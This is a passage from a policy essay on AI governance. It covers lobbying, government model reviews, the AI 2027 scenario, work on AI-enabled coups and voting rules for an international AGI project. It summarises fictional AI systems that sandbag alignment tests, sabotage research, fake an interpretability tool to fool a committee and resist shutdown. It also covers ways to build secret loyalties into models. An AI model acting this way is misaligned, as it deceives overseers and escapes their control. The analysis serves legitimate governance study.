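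The industry can also influence AI law through political donations. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules which "unduly constrain or delay AI development", received $25 million from Brockman and his wife. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which owns part of OpenAI, gave it $50 million. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that the group was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI said the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity. But Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI, and candidates his money helps elect may later vote on whether to make the accord law.

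Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal laws that would override state AI rules. The money supports efforts for more regulation, but it is still a developer's attempt to influence the people who might regulate it. Anthropic could also gain from rules that match what it already does and cost its rivals more.

Some administration officials have ties to the industry themselves. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before joining the government, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. In June Transformer reported that ten administration officials might hold up to $43.8 million of stock in SpaceX or xAI. Officials had also discussed taking government stakes in the leading AI companies, and Altman had reportedly suggested that OpenAI could give up some shares voluntarily. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it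 would lose money whenever it delayed one of the company's models.

Officials could also use the review for their own purposes. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos for offensive cyber operations, possibly with help from Anthropic staff working at the agency. Its director also decides which models the government reviews. If a new model is very good at breaking into computers, the agency has reason to want both to put safeguards on it and to use it. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it promoted the reactors it licensed, but Congress and the courts could see more of its work.

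Political misuse would be harder to spot. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic, though the dispute seemed to be easing by June. Under vague criteria, officials could take the full 30 days to review a model from a company that had annoyed the president and clear a friendlier company's model in three days. Neither Nolan nor Transformer reports that this has happened. The companies would know how long each review took, but they might hesitate to complain about officials who would also review their next models.

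### Self-policing and its critics

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. He mainly argues that the United States is in a race with China in which coming second would probably mean losing, so rules that slow American companies could greatly harm the country. Clayton expects ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk.

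Speed and the chance to experiment are better arguments for self-policing than the race. The companies agreed on the accord in about a week, while the draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan ran to 269 pages and faced resistance from both parties. Nobody yet knows how to write a good legal standard for embedded evaluators, so a voluntary trial could show what works before Congress legislates. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and the companies accepted in its text that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

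Critics can point out that President Biden already tried this approach in 2023, when he obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies. Those commitments may have done some good, but three years later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were breaking into other organisations' systems during tests. Trahan complained that the Force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. Even John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that Congress would eventually have to legislate.

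The race also makes voluntary promises harder to keep. Suppose proper controls would delay each new model by a month. If all six companies accept the delay, none falls behind, but a company that quietly skips the controls gains a month, and the other five cannot tell because nobody has to publish an audit. A company that intends to keep its word therefore has good reason to want enforcement, if only against its competitors. Microsoft and Amazon could skip the controls and gain the same month without breaking any promise.

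## A small committee in charge of a national programme: the AI 2027 scenario

The federal panels and model reviews of 2026 cannot order a company to stop using a model. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional committee that could. The scenario, which the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, covers AI up to about 2030. It has two endings, which diverge when the committee's ten members vote on whether to keep using a model that may be misaligned.

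AI 2027 is a thought experiment, so it is not evidence of how a real committee would behave, and it describes much of its content as guesswork. The team behind it wrote the worse ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then added one in which humans stay in control. Their term "scenario scrutiny", explained in Lawfare, means testing a policy by working out in detail how it might go in practice. For an oversight committee, this means deciding who sees which evidence and when, details that charters often leave vague.

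### How the committee comes about

In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the world because it uses its own models to do AI research. By September 2027 its best model, Agent-4, is a better researcher than any human and handles much of the company's daily work, including its cybersecurity. DeepCent, a Chinese competitor, is two months behind.

Agent-4 is misaligned and has been sabotaging research that might expose it. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so the result suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes of its internals also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. The safety team describes this evidence in a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times* in October.

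In AI 2027, the public is furious and Congress issues subpoenas. The White House responds by amending an existing contract with OpenBrain, without a vote in Congress, to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs down after employees protest, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. The company and government members manage the project jointly, so the committee can direct the work as well as stop it.

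The worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their experiments show that OpenBrain's methods could miss a scheming model, but don't show that Agent-4 is scheming. Their opponents reply that the probes often give false alarms and that a pause would let China take the lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed, with extra safety training and closer monitoring.

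Competition with China makes it easier to justify continuing. The earlier formula for acceptable risk, B / (B + L), applies only if waiting does no harm. If waiting causes a loss C because a rival takes the lead, the limit becomes (B + C) / (B + L). With B at 1, L at 9 and C at 2, the limit rises from 10% to 30%. A committee that believes it is in a close race would accept three times the risk on the same evidence about the model. It would also need good evidence about the rival, since anyone who wants to continue can argue for a larger C.

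### The two votes

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains the model a little and edits its Spec, a document like OpenAI's Model Spec. The warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 is still misaligned. It then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

Agent-5 can predict what evidence would make the committee stop it, and makes sure none appears. It also produces evidence that wins the committee's trust, including a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The committee is delighted and gives Agent-5 more autonomy. A later safety case correctly shows that Agent-5 would refuse malicious requests, but does not cover what Agent-5 might do for its own reasons. In 2030 a successor system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

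In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the members' fears lead the committee to vote 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain doesn't shut down Agent-4 immediately. It locks the shared memory that the copies use to coordinate, so they have to send each other messages in English, which weaker models can check. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it about five times the expertise it had before. The researchers isolate saved versions of Agent-4 and ask each one the same questions about its research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other. This gives OpenBrain the proof that the original briefing lacked, and it shuts Agent-4 down.

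If two members changed sides, the 6–4 vote would become 4–6 and lead to the other ending. The committee hears the same briefing in both endings. It has no better evidence when it votes to slow down, but slowing down gives researchers time to find some.

OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, a model that reasons in readable English. It speeds up research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its plans, and the researchers learn enough from it to build aligned successors. The committee still depends on others for information. By April 2028, AI systems are writing most of the tests and the safety case for Safer-4, the first superintelligent model, and human researchers can't keep up.

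### Nine votes and one briefing

A committee can be wiser than any of its members because one person's mistakes may cancel out another's. Suppose nine members have to judge whether a model is safe to use, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least five of them are. The chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes add up to

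0.251 + 0.251 + 0.161 + 0.060 + 0.010 = 0.733

so the committee is right about 73% of the time.

If all nine rely on the same briefing and vote as it suggests, they are either all right or all wrong. A briefing that is right 60% of the time therefore gives a committee that is right 60% of the time. If misleading evidence leaves each member right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time even when they judge independently. In that case a single member deciding alone would do better. Adding seats helps only if the members have independent evidence that is better than a coin toss:

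| Evidence | 1 member | 9 members | 19 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each member right 60% of the time | 60% | 73% | 81% |
| One shared briefing, right 60% of the time | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Independent, each member right 40% of the time | 40% | 27% | 19% |

Partly independent evidence gives a result in between. If three separate teams each brief three of the nine members, and each team is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. A committee of three, each briefed by a different team, would be just as accurate.

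Asking an AI system for a second opinion may not help either. If nine members each consult their own copy of the same model, they may get the same briefing in nine different wordings. Kokotajlo similarly told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that if up to five companies each run a million copies of one to three top models, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

The quality of evidence matters as well as its independence, since a single briefing that is right 90% of the time beats nine independent members who are each right 60% of the time. The calculation treats a needless pause and a disastrous approval as equally bad mistakes, and it ignores disagreements over how much risk to accept. In the race ending, Agent-5 chooses the evidence and all of it supports the same conclusion, so the errors are not random.

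The size of a committee matters, but so does its access to independent evidence. A nine-member committee that relies on one briefing would gain more from an outside team that can run its own tests than from ten more members. Isolating copies of Agent-4 was useful for the same reason, since the copies could no longer coordinate and the researchers could compare their answers.

### Control of an aligned system

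The scenario raises a different problem if alignment succeeds, because an aligned system obeys someone. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to close the AI projects of five competing companies. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. In return, the companies' leaders get places in the project.

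The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any changes to the Spec, and the models put its orders above those of any individual leader. Voters elected the President but never chose the committee, and most voters know little about it.

During the 2028 presidential campaign, the committee's members argue about who may use Safer-3, the best campaign adviser in the world. They decide to give both major parties equal access, partly from idealism and partly because a dissatisfied member might go to the press. But the administration also releases a smaller version of Safer-4 with undisclosed instructions to improve public opinion of AI. This could help the Vice President, who is running on the administration's record on AI. His opponent wants Congress to control the models, but the Vice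 President argues that Congress would be too slow, and he wins the election easily.

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not think this arrangement could last. Once people understood how much power the committee had, they would demand it back, and the committee would have to give it up or use its AI systems to undermine democracy. A divided committee would be safer, because a member could alert Congress and neither side could use the models against the other. But members who had committed crimes might fear that superintelligent investigators would uncover them if the committee lost control.

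### Routes to an AI-enabled coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper on how a small group could use AI to seize power. In an interview about it, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), the discussion starts with coups that do not use AI. Those need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this check. The paper describes three ways in which that could help a small group:

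- A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally.
- Someone who helps to build a system could give it a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the public but works for him, and builds the same loyalty into its successors.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, hack opponents or design weapons.

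Someone with open authority over AI models could also use it to gain their secret loyalty. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a Spec that tells models to obey the chief executive, who could then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Doing so would probably be legal. A political takeover might not look like a coup, because a leader with much better advice than his opponents could keep winning elections while those elections meant less and less.

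Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards including rules on what people may tell AI systems to do, shared access, outside audits and several overseers. The committee in the slowdown ending adopts some of these, but with gaps.

| Safeguard | What the committee does | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on what AI systems may do | The Spec says models should not help with unapproved attempts to change future models' goals | The committee can approve such a change itself |
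| Shared access | Both major parties get the same campaign help | The public gets only a weaker model |
| Outside audits | Outside researchers join the project to work on alignment | Nobody independent checks the committee's instructions for the public model |
| Several overseers | All members can read the logs of each other's conversations with the models | Members who agree with each other can act without outsiders knowing |

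These measures mostly protect members from each other. They would stop one executive from secretly plotting against the President, but they would not stop the whole committee from acting against the public. An overseer outside the project, such as a court or a committee of Congress, would also need access to the Spec and the logs.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends board-approved limits on how much authority AI systems may have in research. It also calls for advance plans for responding to an internal power grab. Such plans would help against a rogue manager, but if the board itself were trying to seize power, someone else would need the authority and the means to carry them out.

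### Objections to the scenario

The argument about committees depends little on the timetable in *AI 2027*, an obvious point of objection, though slower progress would give members longer to find independent evidence. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors later moved their estimate for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, and put superintelligence at 2034. They have since shortened their forecasts again. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research.

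The assumption that one American company is far ahead matters more. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only a month behind. It also reconsiders whether OpenBrain could simply shut Agent-4 down. Both changes would weaken the committee. If OpenBrain paused, a competitor would soon take the lead, and a vote to shut Agent-4 down would achieve little if the model could resist.

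Other critics doubt that governments would hand over power so easily. In eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, policy researcher Andrea Castagna objects that nobody can simply drop a superintelligence into existing military and government structures. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly anticipated this. In their story, Agent-5 gains influence gradually through useful advice and ordinary lobbying, and they say the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. That answers doubts about superhuman persuasion but leaves open whether armies and ministries could reorganise within months.

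In July 2026 Kokotajlo said the scenario had so far been too pessimistic in one respect, because the leading AI company had not captured the Trump administration as OpenBrain captures the government in the story. He pointed to the administration's disputes with Anthropic, but added that things might be different if OpenAI were in the lead.

*AI 2027* also says that its slowdown ending is not a plan. It describes the ending's assumptions about alignment as optimistic and doesn't endorse many of the choices made in it. In October 2025 Kokotajlo, one of its authors, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the ending was a "terrifying path", not one to aim for.

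### Objections to the work on coups

A commenter on the version of *AI-enabled coups* posted to the online forum LessWrong argued that attempting a coup with AI would also make an AI takeover much easier. The plotters would have to trust their systems to seize power, and could hardly use large numbers of people to control those systems at the same time. The commenter granted that someone who fears misaligned AI above all might see human coups as a lesser worry, since an AI system that takes over a country on a leader's orders and then hands him the power has at least done what he asked.

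Committee members who tried to seize power could also make misalignment harder to detect, because they would have a reason to exclude the researchers and auditors most likely to notice it. A misaligned model could then use them to pursue its own goals while they believed they controlled it.

The safeguards also have drawbacks. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends sharing powerful AI widely so that no small group has it alone, but warns that wide access carries risks. A model that helps a legislature keep up with the executive might also help a terrorist design a pathogen. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest sharing only certain capabilities with broad groups, and allowing the most powerful ones only while many people monitor their use. Someone would still have to decide which capabilities to share, and a committee that made this decision alone would keep much of its power.

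In 2026 the AI Futures Project followed its scenario with a recommendation, *AI 2040*, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan relies less on a committee and more on letting outsiders see the evidence. Companies would publish how they train their models, and several companies in more than one country would reach similar levels of capability. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wants openness about everything except the model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

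Publication addresses both dangers. Rival companies and academics could look for signs of misalignment that a committee's own advisers had missed, and for instructions making a model secretly loyal to someone. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that independent auditors would be much better than nothing, but the public would have to trust them to resist pressure from companies and governments, and to do a difficult job without discussing what they saw. When the interviewer asked if full transparency would be enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator, he said it would not. The public might see what was happening and still be unable to prevent it.

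Critics in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, another forum discussion, worried that governments might start with this plan and then switch to a more authoritarian version. A defender answered that the same could happen under other plans, and that this one at least spreads advanced AI among more companies and countries. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that regulators approve a dangerous model they wrongly believe is safe. He thinks this is most likely in the early years, before scientists understand the systems well and regulators have learned their job. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan overlooks the possibility that the American government would take over the AI companies. The reader argued that if officials came to believe superintelligence was near and as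 dangerous as AI Futures Project says, they would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. A takeover would bring back the question of who should sit on the committee in charge.

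## Proposals for an international AI project and its voting rules

If governments took over frontier AI development, several of them could run it as a joint project. Some proposals would make this project the world's only legal developer of advanced AI, while others would have it operate as a public laboratory alongside private companies. A committee of the member states' representatives would govern the project, so its voting rule would determine whether one large member could approve a model alone.

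### One legal developer

The most sweeping proposal is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most human work. Under their plan, a treaty would ban large training runs everywhere except at the consortium, and member states would require cloud-computing providers to block any run above a set limit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ calculations, which they expected to lower as developers learned to build stronger models with less computing power.

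The United States and China might champion the treaty with a few early supporters, but any country could join. Researchers would work in a single guarded facility cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral place such as Singapore, or in fewer than ten linked laboratories. Members would share the benefits, probably starting with scientific and medical discoveries. Countries that stayed out and members that broke the rules would face export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

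The consortium would start with systems no more capable than existing ones and build stronger ones only after proving these safe. Without proof, it would stop and wait. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would judge the proof or how the members would vote. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the proposal, promises "democratic oversight" and says innovation would go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had found it safe and beneficial. It matters a good deal which group would prevail if they disagreed.

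Secrecy might also give a government a say over a model without letting it see the evidence about that model, an extreme form of information dependence. Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the ban but few people to see the most advanced research. The consortium would vet this research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

### Versions of a "CERN for AI"

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote in its council, although richer members pay more. Several proposals call for a "CERN for AI", but they have different aims.

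The most developed proposal is European. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes an institution that would make trustworthy AI its main scientific problem and pursue several approaches at once. It would cost €30–35 billion over three years, and its "agile and democratic governance" would have to balance decisiveness with oversight. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) sets out a blueprint for it. Scientists would have wide freedom to choose their research, so the governments funding the institution would have less day-to-day control over it.

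The Brussels think tank behind these plans, now called the Centre for Future Generations, has suggested that the EU's RAISE initiative for AI in science could house the research part. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's own plans fall far short of a real CERN for AI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage described a more global joint development effort to make sure that AI is designed safely and in everyone's interest, though he was not sure it was the right plan overall.

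A European laboratory could do useful safety research, but it would have no authority over American or Chinese models. CERN's rule of equal votes would also be hard to copy in a project to build AGI. Equal votes are easier to accept in particle physics because no member expects the results to change the balance of power. A country that supplied half the money and most of the expertise for AGI would probably refuse to let its smallest partners outvote it.

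### How Intelsat divided its votes

Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, is a precedent in which the United States accepted some limits on its power. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications system. COMSAT, a private company that the American government had set up for the purpose, managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

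Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those between the American mainland and Hawaii, which increased the American share. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. Its share fell as new members joined, but the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%.

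The United States could therefore win an ordinary vote alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so some Europeans also had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch for 60 days, but they could not stop it if Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with the United States.

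| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | No more than 40%, however much it used the system |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Body with one vote per country | None | An assembly of member governments |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed, through a set procedure |

Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously in the early years. That may mean the Americans listened to their partners, or that the partners saw little point in voting against a majority they could not beat. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, so weighted voting did not prevent it from doing its job.

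### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this history, but warns that many of the details are surely wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, and very large companies could join later. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join.

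The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval for any other run above 10²⁷ calculations. That is a thousand times the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023, so a treaty with a fixed limit would soon be out of date.

Members would vote in proportion to their share of ownership. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders would together own 15%. Later members could buy 23%, and the last 10% would go to all countries in good standing. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. The project's safety policy would need a two-thirds majority, as would major decisions such as when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what limits to put on the document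 that sets out the model's values.

The list of major decisions does not include starting a training run, so the United States could start one over the objections of every other member unless the safety policy said otherwise. "Deploy" might not cover using a model for the project's own research, in which case the partners might have no vote on using a model until its release.

The two-thirds rule is also ambiguous, because companies can own equity but only countries can vote. Suppose companies bought the whole 23% and the reserved 10% carried no votes. The founders would then have all the votes, and the United States would have 52 out of 67, or 78%, enough to make every major decision alone. If the rule instead meant two-thirds of all equity, including equity without votes, the United States would need the support of every other founder, because their combined 15% would bring its 52% to 67%,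 just over two-thirds.

In Forethought's summary of the plan, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six out of nine. This second condition would close the gap, but the draft treaty omits it, possibly by oversight. Without it, the United States might be able to make major decisions alone instead of needing five partners.

### Seats, votes and influence

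A simpler, made-up project shows why a state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. It has six member states and 100 votes. One large state has 52 votes, two medium-sized states have 12 each, and three small states have 8 each.

If 51 votes are enough to pass a decision, the large state decides everything. The other five states have 48% of the votes but can never change a result.

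Now suppose a decision needs 67 votes. The large state needs another 15, which any two partners can provide, since even two small ones have 16 between them. The other states together have only 48 votes, so nothing can pass unless the large state agrees.

The Banzhaf index measures a member's influence by how often its vote is decisive. There are 32 possible combinations of yes votes among the five smaller members, including the one in which none of them votes yes. The large state wins when at least two of them vote with it. This rules out the empty combination and the five with a single yes vote, leaving 32 − 1 − 5 = 26 winning combinations. The large state is decisive in all 26, because each would fail without it.

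A smaller member is decisive only when exactly one other smaller member votes yes with the large state. It has four possible partners, so this happens in 4 cases. The decisive votes add up to 26 + (5 × 4) = 46. The large state's share is 26/46, or about 57%. Each of the others has 4/46, or about 9%, so the medium-sized states with 12 votes have the same share as the states with 8.

If the quota rises from 67 to 69, the large state and two small ones no longer meet it, because their combined total is 68. The large state then needs either a medium-sized state and one other, or all three small states.

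| Member | Votes | Influence at 51 | Influence at 67 | Influence at 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large state | 52 | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Each medium-sized state | 12 | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| Each small state | 8 | 0% | 9% | 7% |

A diplomat who bargained for 12 votes instead of 8 would have gained nothing at a quota of 67, and would have done better to ask for a quota of 69.

The smaller states can also gain by acting together. At a threshold of 67, the large state can make a deal with whichever two of the five ask for least. If the five agree to vote as a bloc, the large state has to satisfy the whole bloc, and their combined influence rises from 43% to 50%. This is a good reason for other democracies to form a coalition before they start talks with the United States, as Forethought recommends.

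The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but a state that depends on the large one for its defence may hardly ever vote against it. The index also leaves out power that doesn't come from votes. The Netherlands might have only a percent or two of the votes in Forethought's project, but a Dutch company, ASML, makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government could threaten to withhold them. A seat can be useful even to a member who is always outvoted, because that member may still see the documents and can warn others.

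### Stopping a model already in use

A high quota makes it harder to release a model, but it can also make it harder to withdraw one. Suppose the six members approve a model, and a year later every member except the large state believes that it is deceiving its users. Those members have only 48 votes, so they cannot order the project to withdraw the model under any of the quotas in the table.

The project could avoid this by letting each approval expire after, say, six months. Renewal would then require another 67 votes, and a deadlock would end the model's use rather than prolong it. Intelsat's 60-day rule instead made it easier to go ahead after a delay. That was reasonable for a satellite launch, where a mistake would mainly cost money.

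Forethought's proposal includes physical safeguards as well as votes. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If each leader could use a switch alone, New Zealand could stop a model that it had almost no power to vote down. The other members might not accept that, because a mistaken or blackmailed leader could also shut the project down.

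If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Each founder would count equally here, however many votes it held. These measures are meant to deter the United States from seizing the project once it had AGI. They might not work, because a government has many ways to disable a switch on its own territory, but a written voting rule alone would offer even less protection.

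### Deciding for countries that stay outside

Fewer than one person in ten lives in the nine countries that Forethought proposes as founders. Forethought admits that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to avoid leaving every decision to one nation. This defence relies on output legitimacy, the idea that good results can justify an institution. But outsiders would not know the results when the project started, and if it built a misaligned model, they would be harmed along with its members.

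In return for staying out of frontier training, non-member countries in good standing could buy access to some of the models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. The project would divide half of the reserved 10% of equity equally among the qualifying countries and the other half by population. If 150 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03% of the total equity from the equal half, and a country with a tenth of their combined population would get another 0.5%.

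This arrangement would compensate non-members without seeking their consent. The project would decide by a two-thirds vote whether a non-member was in good standing, and a country that lost its standing would be shut out of AI-related trade. In Bovens's terms, members could call outsiders to account without being accountable to them. Hausenloy and colleagues try to solve this by opening their consortium to everyone, though a poor country that joined mainly to keep its supply of chips would have had little choice.

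Intelsat's later structure suggests a partial remedy. From 1973 it had an assembly with one vote per country alongside bodies with weighted votes. An AI project could let a similar assembly that includes non-members decide a few questions, such as who is in good standing, and leave urgent technical decisions to a smaller board.

### Breadth and speed

Intelsat's founders negotiated their first agreements in about two years, from 1962 to 1964. The United States preferred a small group because it would be quicker, and expected developing countries to join later on its terms. Talks with the wider membership about permanent agreements began in February 1969, and the agreements took effect four years later. The second round was slower partly because more countries took part and partly because the members were reducing American power.

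Intelsat's founders could move quickly in 1964 because they had promised to renegotiate. Forethought's proposal copies this idea, with permanent arrangements due within five years of the first AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. But the promise was more credible for satellites, because a global system needed ground stations in other countries, so the United States still needed their cooperation in 1969. A state that controlled AGI might not need anyone else's cooperation. Renegotiating on a fixed date a few years after the treaty would be safer, because the smaller members would be more likely to have something to bargain with.

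A United Nations project would include more of the world from the start. Forethought considers such a project more legitimate but less feasible, since disputes in the Security Council could paralyse it. Even a smaller coalition might be slower than a single government or company, and so could fall behind competitors.

### One project and the concentration of power

A single international project could make rule by a small group more or less likely, depending on what would happen without it. The most likely alternative might be a project run by the US government alone. If so, an international project would add checks by giving partner countries votes, encrypted shares of the model weights and access to kill switches. Forethought argues that coalitions are less likely than single democracies to become authoritarian, because each member fears domination by the others and will insist on safeguards.

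Choosing a single project over several well-regulated companies removes a check, because employees who distrusted the project could not move to a rival and its models could not be compared with an independent developer's. Forethought lists concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of centralising, although it tentatively prefers an international project overall.

A monopoly could also make it easier for a committee to be cautious. In the earlier example of a close race, fear of a rival tripled the risk that a committee would accept. Without a serious rival, the same committee would demand stronger evidence of alignment before going ahead. But a project that left out China would still have a rival, and its members could argue that they had no time to wait.

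### Advice and dialogue

Existing international bodies are much weaker than any of those proposed. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and report every year on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. They work from existing research and may not tell governments what to do. Because every country has a vote in the General Assembly, the panel has broader input legitimacy than nine founding states could claim. But the panel cannot delay a model, and the United States voted against the list of members in February 2026. Hausenloy and colleagues think a similar scientific body could complement their consortium.

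The United States and China agreed in late September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match, except that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

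Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

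Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. This did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance.

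The warning channel is the most concrete result so far, but it is still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to pass on. Trump's Super Intelligence Force was still considering whether to recommend such a requirement in the United States.

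Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries would allow. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would seem to rule out a treaty like MAGIC while he is president. A working channel would still be useful. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese hospital, a prompt warning could help Chinese officials recognise the attack as an accident before they treated it as an act of war.

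## Experts or elected representatives: the arguments over who should decide

Each member of an international AI project would have to decide whether to send a scientist or a politician to the project's committee. Plato thought the wisest people should govern, and philosophers have argued ever since about how much authority knowledge gives anyone. Some people would leave alignment decisions to experts because the evidence is hard to judge. Others would leave them to elected bodies because someone has to decide how much risk to accept. Some critics doubt that more public participation is the right goal, and some people don't want any single body to make the final decision.

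### Leaving it to experts

The political scientist Robert Dahl called government by a qualified few "guardianship". He opposed it, but in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) he tried to present the case for it fairly. The argument is that people already trust doctors and engineers with their lives, so it seems odd to trust amateurs with the hardest public decisions.

AI strengthens this case because voters can usually respond to a government's mistakes by electing a different one, but they might not get a second chance if humans lose control of an AI system. Understanding the evidence also takes weeks of work, which few people will do when their own vote almost never changes the result. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #4* (June 2026) that the public "has no idea what it is talking about".

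Dahl replied that guardians would need moral understanding and a reliable wish to serve the public, as well as technical knowledge. Studying neural networks provides only the technical knowledge. Dahl had made a similar argument about nuclear strategy in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). The physicists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had no more authority than other citizens to judge whether a weapon could be too terrible to build.

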